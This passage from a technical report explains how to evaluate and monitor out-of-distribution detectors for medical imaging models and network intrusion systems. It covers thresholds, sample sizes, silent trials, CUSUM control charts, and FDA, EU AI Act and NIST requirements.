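| Compare with simple checks | The detector adds nothing, or the test is too easy | Arp and colleagues |
| Report each shift and subgroup separately | A good average hides a serious weakness | Zadorozhny and colleagues, extended by inference |
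| Run the detector silently beside normal work | The test data differs from the daily stream | Medical guidance, extended by inference to detectors |
| Measure what people do with the flags | Staff ignore or misread correct flags | Medical guidance, extended by inference to detectors |

### Fixing the target and the threshold

The intended use determines which result matters most. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a system that warns engineers about changed data by how well it detects the change. For a system that refers uncertain cases to clinicians, they recommend measuring accuracy on the cases it does not refer. In their ultrasound tests, different detectors did best on these two measures. Listing the data shifts to be tested in advance also prevents a team from reporting only those on which its detector did well.

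A security team also has to describe the attacker it expects. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming that attackers adapt to the system and, where possible, that they know how it works.

Next, a study should choose every setting using data kept separate from the test data. Some of the best results described earlier don't meet this standard, including those for the reduced liver-scan features and the network layers in SAFE-NID. The study should also settle on the primary model and use it in the OOD test. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* describes an OOD test that originally used a separately trained network. The researchers had to repeat it with the diagnostic model they were proposing.

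*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) shows why a fixed threshold is informative. The researchers tested six detectors on a deployed model that outlines the liver on CT scans. They set each detector's threshold using 400 patients, then applied it to 400 others from the hospital's database and to 100 patients from 69 outside sites in seven countries. They counted an outline as a failure if it needed major editing.

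The best detector, Pairwise Surface DSC, compares the outlines from five versions of the network and measures how much of their surfaces lies within 2 mm of each other. The less they agree, the more abnormal the score. Ensembling, in the table below, also measures disagreement among the five networks.

| Detector | Internal: failures caught | Internal: false-alarm rate | External: failures caught | External: false-alarm rate |
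|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Surface DSC | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |
| Ensembling | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |

Pairwise Surface DSC's false-alarm rate nearly doubled from the internal scans to the external ones, even though its AUROC rose from 97% to 100%. Anyone who saw only the AUROC would conclude that it worked at least as well on the external scans.

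Bennett and colleagues chose the thresholds that maximised the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This gives a percentage point of either rate the same weight, even though only 3% of the internal scans were failures. At its chosen threshold, the best detector flagged 13 scans correctly and about 46 falsely.

The results also depend on who defines a failure. One radiologist labelled the scans used to set the thresholds, but three readers labelled the test scans by majority vote. That radiologist alone would have counted 10% of the internal test scans as failures, compared with 3% under the majority vote. A study should therefore set its definition of a failure when it sets the threshold, and keep both unchanged for testing.

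### Unfamiliar shifts, sites and dates

A detector trained on one type of shift may do well on that type but poorly on others, so the test should include types not used in tuning. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend averaging several random forests, each trained on a different type of OOD scan, when a hospital can't predict which type it will receive. They argue that consistent results on withheld types would indicate that the forests do not rely on differences between scanners.

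If all the out-of-distribution (OOD) scans come from different hospitals than the ordinary ones, every forest could be relying on the source of the scans. To rule this out, a study needs ordinary and OOD scans from the same hospital and scanner.

Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and a standard classifier caught 96% of the malware. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 85%. The web address of Google's store was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so the classifier had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from.

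A test at a new site may use an unchanged model or one that developers have first adapted to that site. *Cone-beam CT-based synthetic CT generation for adaptive radiotherapy* distinguishes the two and calls the first "locked" external validation. A detector may need a new threshold at each hospital, so a study should report the detector's error rates before and after resetting the threshold. The rates before resetting show what happens if nobody notices that the threshold is wrong. A study also needs data collected after the training period, for the reasons given in the section on malware.

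### Comparing with simple checks

Arp and colleagues tested Kitsune, a network anomaly detector made of 13 autoencoders, against a rule that only counts packets. The data was a 119-minute recording from a network of three computers and nine household devices, one of which became infected with Mirai, malware that recruits devices into a botnet. The rule counts the packets in each ten-second window and flags any count outside these limits:

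$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \quad \text{and} \quad Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1).$$

A quarter of the counts in ordinary traffic are below $Q_1$ and a quarter are above $Q_3$. If $Q_1$ is 400 packets and $Q_3$ is 600, the limits are 100 and 900.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the packet-counting rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The rule may not work on a real network, where an attack might be a tiny part of the traffic, but in this recording all harmless activity seemed to stop when the attack began. The comparison shows that the recording was too easy to justify Kitsune's complexity.

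For medical images, the obvious simple way to recognise a new scanner is to read the metadata in the file's header. Wong and colleagues did not compare their scanner classifiers with this check. A detector that does no better than this check may still be useful for detecting other shifts, which is one reason to report results for each shift separately.

A study should report the miss rate separately for each type of out-of-distribution input, because the overall rate can hide a failure on one type. If a test contains 900 images of the wrong body part and 100 of an unfamiliar disease, a detector that catches all the former and none of the latter has an overall miss rate of only 10%. A hospital should also check the false-alarm rate separately for groups such as the very old and for known but rare conditions, which Zadorozhny and colleagues warn about too.

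### How many cases are enough?

Even a detector that misses nothing in a test may have a high miss rate. If its true miss rate is $m$, the probability of no misses in $n$ independent cases is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives the upper limit on $m$ at 95% confidence:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a detector misses none of 300 independent test cases, a team can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. The same calculation applies to false alarms. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team needs about 300,000 independent benign inputs with none flagged.

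Published tests are often small. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for an OOD check on 50 brain scans and 50 OOD images. The check caught all the OOD images, which included photographs and X-rays but no other kinds of brain scan.

| OOD cases, none missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 (liver failures at external sites) | 45% |
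| 13 (liver failures, internal) | 21% |
| 50 (brain tumour study) | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |

Bennett and colleagues give a confidence interval of 100% to 100% for their best detector's detection rate. They calculated it by repeatedly resampling their own cases. The detector had caught all 13 of the cases it was meant to catch, so every resample also gave a rate of 100%. The interval therefore doesn't reflect the uncertainty that comes from having so few cases to detect.

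A test that allows no misses also rejects many good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass a 300-case test only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow some misses. For example, one miss in 473 cases gives the same 1% upper limit on the miss rate as no misses in 300.

All these figures assume that each case adds independent information. Repeated scans of a patient share the same anatomy and often the same scanner, so if the detector misses one scan, it will probably miss the next. The effective number of cases is roughly

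$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of inputs from each patient or device, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the detector's results on two of them. If 300 scans come from 100 patients, with three scans each and a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 150 cases. The upper limit on the miss rate is then 2% instead of 1%.

Correlation between flows can reduce the effective count much more. Suppose 300,000 benign flows come from 300 devices, with 1,000 flows each. If flows from the same device have a correlation of just 0.01, the sample is equivalent to about 27,000 independent flows. If the detector flags none, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 1 in 9,000, far above 1 in 100,000. The formula is only approximate for events this rare, but it shows why a large number of flows can be misleading.

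The Amsterdam dataset has 58,142 rows from 15,753 patients, because each day in intensive care has its own row. Its smallest OOD group contains four patients, too few to conclude much about any detector. The simplest way to handle repeated scans is to use one per patient, as Bennett and colleagues did. But patients at one hospital share its scanners and procedures, so adding more of them provides little evidence of how the detector will work at another hospital.

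### Running the detector silently

In a silent trial, a system processes live data but hides its output from the people making decisions. Researchers can then compare its output with what actually happened without affecting anyone's care. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes a lack of local evidence on how medical AI performs and whether it is safe.

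Silent trials of diagnostic models show that results on stored data can be misleading. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is due to a blockage. The model's AUROC fell from 90% in development to 50% in the silent trial. The researchers traced the problem to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected, and in the image format. After corrections, the AUROC was between 85% and 91% in two further silent trials.

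A detector threshold set from historical data could prove wrong in live use, as happened with the thresholds of a breast cancer screening model. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the model initially recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another, both above target. After about two weeks, the researchers reset the thresholds using the new data, and the rates in the next period fell to 6.7% and 10%.

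These trials tested the primary model. So did *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), which ran a commercial chest X-ray model silently at five UK hospital sites. No prospective or silent trial of an OOD detector in a hospital seems to have been published. Bennett and colleagues come closest, but they used stored scans and first removed those that were non-diagnostic or showed only part of the liver. A detector in daily use would have to handle such scans.

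*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most trials reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer checked the system's output against what clinicians established on site. For a detector, this check has to include inputs it did not flag, since any it missed will be among them.

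*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented tests on unusual images, including images of anatomy outside the training distribution, before a system influences care. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent period to measure how often patients fall outside the group a model supports.

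In network security, Arp and colleagues recommend deploying a system to uncover problems that laboratory tests can't reveal, though they accept that privacy and ethical concerns sometimes prevent this. More than half of the papers they reviewed relied at least partly on laboratory tests alone. *Dual-layer edge intelligence for secure real-time medical IoT*, which proposes an intrusion detector for hospital devices, used the CICIDS2017 dataset. It acknowledges that performance on a real hospital network will differ, and that only a prospective study can establish by how much.

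### Do people act correctly on the flags?

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a detector's output, because they don't see it. People may follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

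A detector is supposed to prevent such errors by flagging cases where the reader should distrust the model. It could also make them worse if readers take the absence of a flag as confirmation that the model is right. A study of how people respond should therefore include both cases the detector flags and cases it misses.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. It also describes a live experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before AI assistance and 69.2% after. Using many operators doesn't make up for having so few patients, just as repeating scans doesn't.

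### A study of a chest X-ray detector

Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays of adults a day and wants a model to identify those that look normal, so that radiologists can read them last. The detector should return unfamiliar X-rays to the ordinary queue. The hospital can accept four false alarms a day, a rate of 2%, and wants a miss rate below 10% for each kind of shift.

For a chest X-ray model, the study lists three kinds of image that the detector should flag: images that should not have reached the model, such as a child's X-ray, images from new machines on which the model is less accurate, and images of diseases absent from the training data. The developers tune the detector with side views and hand X-rays, then fix the threshold. They test it on other images sent to the model by mistake, such as children's and abdominal X-rays. The test X-rays of an unfamiliar disease, such as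 a collapsed lung, come from the same machines as the ordinary chest X-rays, so that the detector can't recognise them by their source.

For each shift, the team collects X-rays from 300 patients, one per patient. If the detector misses no more than 20, the upper limit on its miss rate stays just under 10%. The team also tests 3,000 ordinary X-rays from different patients, taken after the training period. If the detector flags 60 of them, its false-alarm rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.6%, so the hospital would need a slightly higher threshold or a larger test to be confident of meeting its false-alarm limit. The team repeats the test at a second hospital and compares the detector with a check of the file header and a brightness histogram.

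The detector would probably fail on unfamiliar diseases, since Cao and colleagues found that detectors did no better than guessing on chest findings withheld from training. The hospital could still use it to catch misdirected images, as long as radiologists knew that an unflagged X-ray might show a disease absent from the model's training data.

The team then runs the detector silently for three months, or about 18,000 X-rays. Radiologists read every X-ray as usual, and the team can find many of the detector's misses by checking their reports. Three months is long enough to measure false alarms, but if a disease appears once a month, the team would see only three cases. Collecting 300 would take 25 years, so evidence on rare diseases has to come from archives at many hospitals.

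Finally, the hospital shows the flags for a random half of the X-rays and hides them for the rest. It compares how long patients with urgent findings wait for a diagnosis and how many urgent findings radiologists miss in each half, and it measures how much time the false alarms take.

### A study of a network detector

Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day from 10,000 devices, and its security team can handle 100 false flags a day if software groups them by device. The false-alarm rate must be no higher than 1 in 100,000 flows. The detector must also recognise new attacks, including those that imitate normal traffic, without flagging traffic from new software or a new office.

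The team sets the threshold on four weeks of traffic and tests it on the next eight. One day of testing is not enough to show that the rate of false flags is below the limit, because flows from a device are related and a software update can affect thousands of devices at once. If flows were independent, a single day with about 80 false flags or fewer would be enough. To account for this dependence, the team reports the number of false flags for each day, including the worst, and covers a full cycle of backups and updates. It also tests harmless traffic from another office and counts those flags as false alarms.

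Authorised testers stage the attacks on the company's own machines, so that malicious and harmless traffic share the same network. The developers may tune the detector on password guessing and flooding, but the test uses other attacks, such as logins with stolen passwords, botnet traffic and infiltration. Each staged attack counts as one case, even if it produces 100,000 flows. If the detector catches all 30 attacks of one type, the upper limit on its miss rate for similar attacks is still 9.5%.

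That limit also applies only to the mix of attacks the testers chose. In a second round, the testers learn how the detector works and try to evade it, following Arp and colleagues' advice on adaptive attackers. The report should give the results of the two rounds separately.

The team compares the detector with simple rules, such as packet counts and payload lengths, at the same number of false flags per day. It also keeps flows with uncertain labels in the test. Arp and colleagues warn against removing them, because a detector in use will receive them too. Matejek and colleagues removed such flows from CICIDS2017.

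During the eight-week test, the detector receives a copy of the traffic and the analysts don't see its flags. The team investigates the flags afterwards, since some may be real attacks that other tools missed. The team can't know how many real attacks the detector missed, so the staged attacks remain the main evidence of its miss rate.

In the last stage, analysts see the flags during their normal shifts while the testers carry out further attacks without warning. The company records how often analysts isolate the right device, how long they take, and how often they interrupt legitimate work. If analysts dismiss correct flags as harmless, the company needs to change how it presents the flags or trains staff before relying on the detector.

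## What must be monitored after deployment, and what do regulators require?

Monitoring after deployment has to cover the input stream as a whole, the primary model's accuracy, and the detector itself. US and EU law require medical device manufacturers to track their products' performance, but none of the rules or guidance described below sets a maximum miss rate or false-alarm rate for an out-of-distribution detector. For security tools, EU product law mainly covers whether attackers can break into the tool.

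### One unusual input or a changed stream

A detector scores each input separately, so it should flag a hand X-ray sent to a chest model even if nothing else has changed that day. Stream monitoring compares this week's inputs as a group with those of an ordinary week, and can reveal a change even when no single image looks odd.

Suppose a hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day, and a software update on the X-ray machine raises every score by half a standard deviation. Most images stay below the threshold, but the change shows up in the daily average. The average of 100 independent scores has a tenth of the standard deviation of a single score, so the update moves it by five of its own standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance. The hand X-ray exceeds the threshold but barely affects the average. Even if it scores ten standard deviations above normal, it moves the daily average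 by only one of the average's standard deviations, which often happens by chance.

### Control charts

Factories use statistical process control to detect when a machine is out of adjustment. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* applies the method to medical AI. The method separates common-cause variation, the ordinary day-to-day differences, from special-cause variation, which has a specific cause that someone can find and perhaps correct. A control chart plots a summary of the data over time, with limits that ordinary variation seldom crosses.

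The simplest control chart sets its limits three standard deviations either side of the mean. If a hospital's daily average score is normally 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the chart raises an alarm below 7 or above 13. If the daily averages are independent and normally distributed, this produces about one false alarm a year. But the chart takes 44 days on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation, because it treats each day separately.

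A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from the mean. If $x_i$ is the average score on day $i$ and $\mu_0$ is the usual mean, the running sum is

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - \mu_0 - k).$$

The allowance $k$ stops ordinary variation from building up. A second sum tracks falls in the same way, and the chart raises an alarm when either one passes a limit $h$. Common settings are half a standard deviation for $k$ and four for $h$. Here is what might happen in the example after a scanner update:

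| Day | Average score | Added to the sum | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 11.1 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

No single day comes near 13, but the sum passes 4 on the sixth day. With these settings, a CUSUM chart detects a rise of one standard deviation in about eight days on average. It also raises a false alarm about every 168 days, so a hospital with a separate chart for each of 20 scanners would have about 43 false alarms a year.

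### A test on radiology images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) tested both charts on CT slices and chest X-rays. The team included researchers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

They trained a network to extract features and averaged the features of the ordinary training images into one reference vector. Each new image's score was the cosine similarity between its features and that vector, which is lower when the two point in different directions. They set the limits using the mean and standard deviation of the training images' scores. They flagged any single image whose score was more than three standard deviations from the mean. To monitor the stream, they averaged each day's scores and charted the averages.

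The streams simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. At most 1% of images were OOD during the first 30 days, and the share then rose.

| Ordinary images | OOD images | OOD images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | OOD share after day 30 | CUSUM alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices across the body | CT slices in other planes | 98.5% | 11.6% | 3–5% | Two days after the change |
| Adult chest X-rays | Other kinds of scan | 98.4% | 0.9% | 2–4% | On the first day |
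| Adult chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% | 3–5% | Within a day, but also before the change |

On the CT stream, the three-standard-deviation chart raised an alarm on day 34, and most later days stayed just inside its limits. Zamzmi and colleagues conclude that this chart suits single images and CUSUM suits streams, because daily averaging hides the unusual images. Their comparison may exaggerate the difference, because they describe limits based on the spread of individual images. If they also used those limits for daily averages, they were about ten times too wide.

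If scores were normally distributed, limits of three standard deviations would flag about 0.3% of ordinary images, but these limits flagged 11.6% and 14.9%. A hospital should therefore set its limits by counting alarms on its own ordinary data. On a day with four children's X-rays among 100, the detector would flag about three of the children's X-rays and 14 of the adults'. Because most flagged images would be ordinary, the individual flags would give little help in finding out how the stream of images had changed, even when the chart showed that it had.

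The CT result is weaker evidence than it looks because the network was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of OOD slice it was tested on. The children's X-rays came from a different collection than the adult ones, and the detector also flagged 85.2% of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. It may have reacted to the source of the images rather than the patients' ages. Zamzmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify the cause of a change. Thirty days without a change are also too few to measure how often a chart raises false alarms.

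### Monitoring before the diagnoses arrive

A hospital can use control charts to monitor the detector's scores without waiting for diagnoses, since a biopsy result can take weeks and a missed cancer may go undetected for years. It can also chart the share of inputs flagged, the share of patients the primary model calls positive, how often radiologists overrule that model, and the scanner models and patient ages recorded in the file headers.

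None of these metrics tracks accuracy. If the share of positive results rises from 8% to 12%, the cause could be an outbreak or a fault in the model. The model can also become less accurate while every metric stays flat, for instance if a new disease looks much like a familiar one.

The hospital therefore also needs correct labels for a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones. Suppose radiologists re-read 50 unflagged X-rays a week, and the primary model was wrong on 3% of such X-rays in its silent trial. After four weeks, the team would expect about six errors in 200 X-rays, and 15 would be strong evidence that accuracy had fallen. A security team can also check a random sample of unflagged traffic, though the correct labels may arrive as late as they do for malware.

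### When to reset a threshold

A hospital should reset a threshold only after someone has found the cause of a change and checked that the primary model is still accurate on the new images. Software that resets the threshold automatically skips these steps. Suppose a worn part in a scanner raises scores by 0.1 standard deviations a month. A fixed threshold that flagged 5% of images at the start flags 33% after a year, and somebody will investigate. If the software instead resets the threshold each month to flag 5% of the previous month's images, the rate stays at about 6% and nobody notices that the scanner is getting worse. The threshold has also risen by 1.1 standard deviations, so an unfamiliar image from a scanner in good condition, scoring 2.5 standard deviations above the original mean, would have been flagged in the first month but would now pass.

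Attackers can exploit the same weakness. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that a profile of normal traffic becomes inaccurate if nobody updates it. But if the system constantly updates the profile, an attacker can start with a little malicious activity and increase it slowly until the system treats it as normal.

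One remedy is to keep a chart with a fixed baseline, even if the threshold for individual flags moves. In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) monitored the health of babies born in 2005 against baseline rates from births in 2001 to 2004, so a gradual decline during 2005 could not shift the baseline. Zamzmi and colleagues list dynamic thresholds among the advantages of control charts, but the method they describe sets its limits from fixed training data, which is safer.

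### Flagged cases and broken detectors

When a detector flags a scan, the hospital should withhold the model's answer or mark it as unreliable, and a radiologist should read the scan at least as soon as they would have without the model. Staff should record the detector's score and threshold, the versions of the model and detector, and what they eventually found. The hospital can use these records to tell whether each flag came from a misdirected scan, new equipment or an unfamiliar disease, or was a false alarm. It should not add flagged scans to the detector's reference data until someone has established why they were flagged, because the detector would learn to accept similar scans.

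After an alarm about the stream, the hospital has to look for a cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends doing this with the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians. Somebody also needs the authority to switch the model off during the investigation.

A broken detector may raise no flags, which can look like good news. The hypothetical chest X-ray detector described earlier would flag about four of 200 ordinary images a day. By chance, it would flag none on about 2% of days, but this would happen on both days in only about one in 3,000 pairs of consecutive days. An alert for too few flags therefore helps to catch faults.

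A more direct check is to run a fixed set of stored images through the detector every morning. If their scores change, something in the software has changed, such as the way it resizes images. Upgrading the primary model can also change the scores, so the hospital has to refit and retest the detector after each upgrade. If the detector crashes, the safe response is to treat every input as flagged. But a company that automatically blocks flagged traffic would shut down its own network by doing this, so it needs another tool to fall back on.

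### What the FDA requires and recommends

FDA regulations require manufacturers to run a quality system that manages the risk of undesirable changes in performance, and to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. These duties apply to all medical devices, with or without AI.

FDA's specific advice on AI is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft issued on 7 January. FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), at the start of October 2026 the agency made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, so the guidance was still a draft then. In FDA guidance, "should" means that the agency recommends something but does not require it.

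The draft covers unfamiliar inputs mainly through labelling and testing. Manufacturers should list the compatible scanners and acceptable ways of taking images, explain how to make sure input data suits the device, and describe all known limitations, such as a training set with few examples of a rare form of a disease. Where the risk justifies it, they should also test how well the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". A manufacturer could follow this advice without adding an OOD detector. But a label can only cover problems the manufacturer foresaw, and users may not read it.

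The FDA also recommends a plan for monitoring a device's performance after it goes on sale, including changes in its inputs and in how people use it. The agency notes that users may be less likely to notice a decline in performance when a highly automated system leaves them little to do. Whether a plan is required depends on the route to market, according to MedTech Dive's account of the draft. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which are shown to be substantially equivalent to an existing device, typically don't need one. The FDA may require a plan for a new type of device that enters through the De Novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices.

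The FDA first finalised its guidance on changing a device after it goes on sale in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). The current final version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A plan could, for example, cover retraining on images from a new scanner or resetting a detector's threshold at each hospital. The guidance does not require a manufacturer to have a plan.

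The FDA has not settled how to measure drift. In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real World*, it asked the public how to detect changes in inputs and outputs, and stated that the document set out no proposed or final expectations. Monitoring may become more important for devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, in which the agency considers accepting more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

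### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act became law in 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

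As adopted in 2024, the Act places medical AI in the second group if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, which is the case for most diagnostic software. Four of its articles bear on detectors:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust throughout their lives, and as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings.
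- Article 14 requires a design that lets people notice anomalies, disregard the system's output and stop the system. It also requires that they can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it. So far as that organisation controls the input data, it must make sure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.
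- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use.

An OOD detector could help with all four, but the articles do not require one. Recital 75 comes closest, with the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it operates outside predetermined boundaries. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties.

Hospitals and manufacturers already have duties in this area before 2028. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to gather data on devices in use and report serious incidents. Article 72 of the AI Act lets them add the AI monitoring to their existing plan under that regulation instead of running a separate system.

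### Rules for security tools

Most intrusion and malware detectors probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act counts AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or utilities such as water and electricity, but recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A program that only looks for intruders on a power company's network is therefore not high-risk on that ground, though one that also controls the power supply could be.

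The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices in general. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026, and the main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The law puts intrusion detection systems in a class of important products that need an outside assessment. However, its essential requirements concern the product's own security, such as safe default settings and updates that fix vulnerabilities, and do not set a minimum share of attacks that a detector must catch.

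In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that developers demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, document how far its results generalise beyond the conditions of its development, and monitor it in use. The framework is voluntary and sets no minimum performance threshold.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, has more force because federal agencies have to apply its baseline controls. One of these, SI-4, requires agencies to monitor their systems for attacks. An addition to SI-4 calls for testing the monitoring tools at intervals the agency chooses, but it is optional because none of the three standard baselines includes it. A company or agency that wants evidence of a detector's miss rate therefore has to require it in the purchase contract or stage its own attacks.
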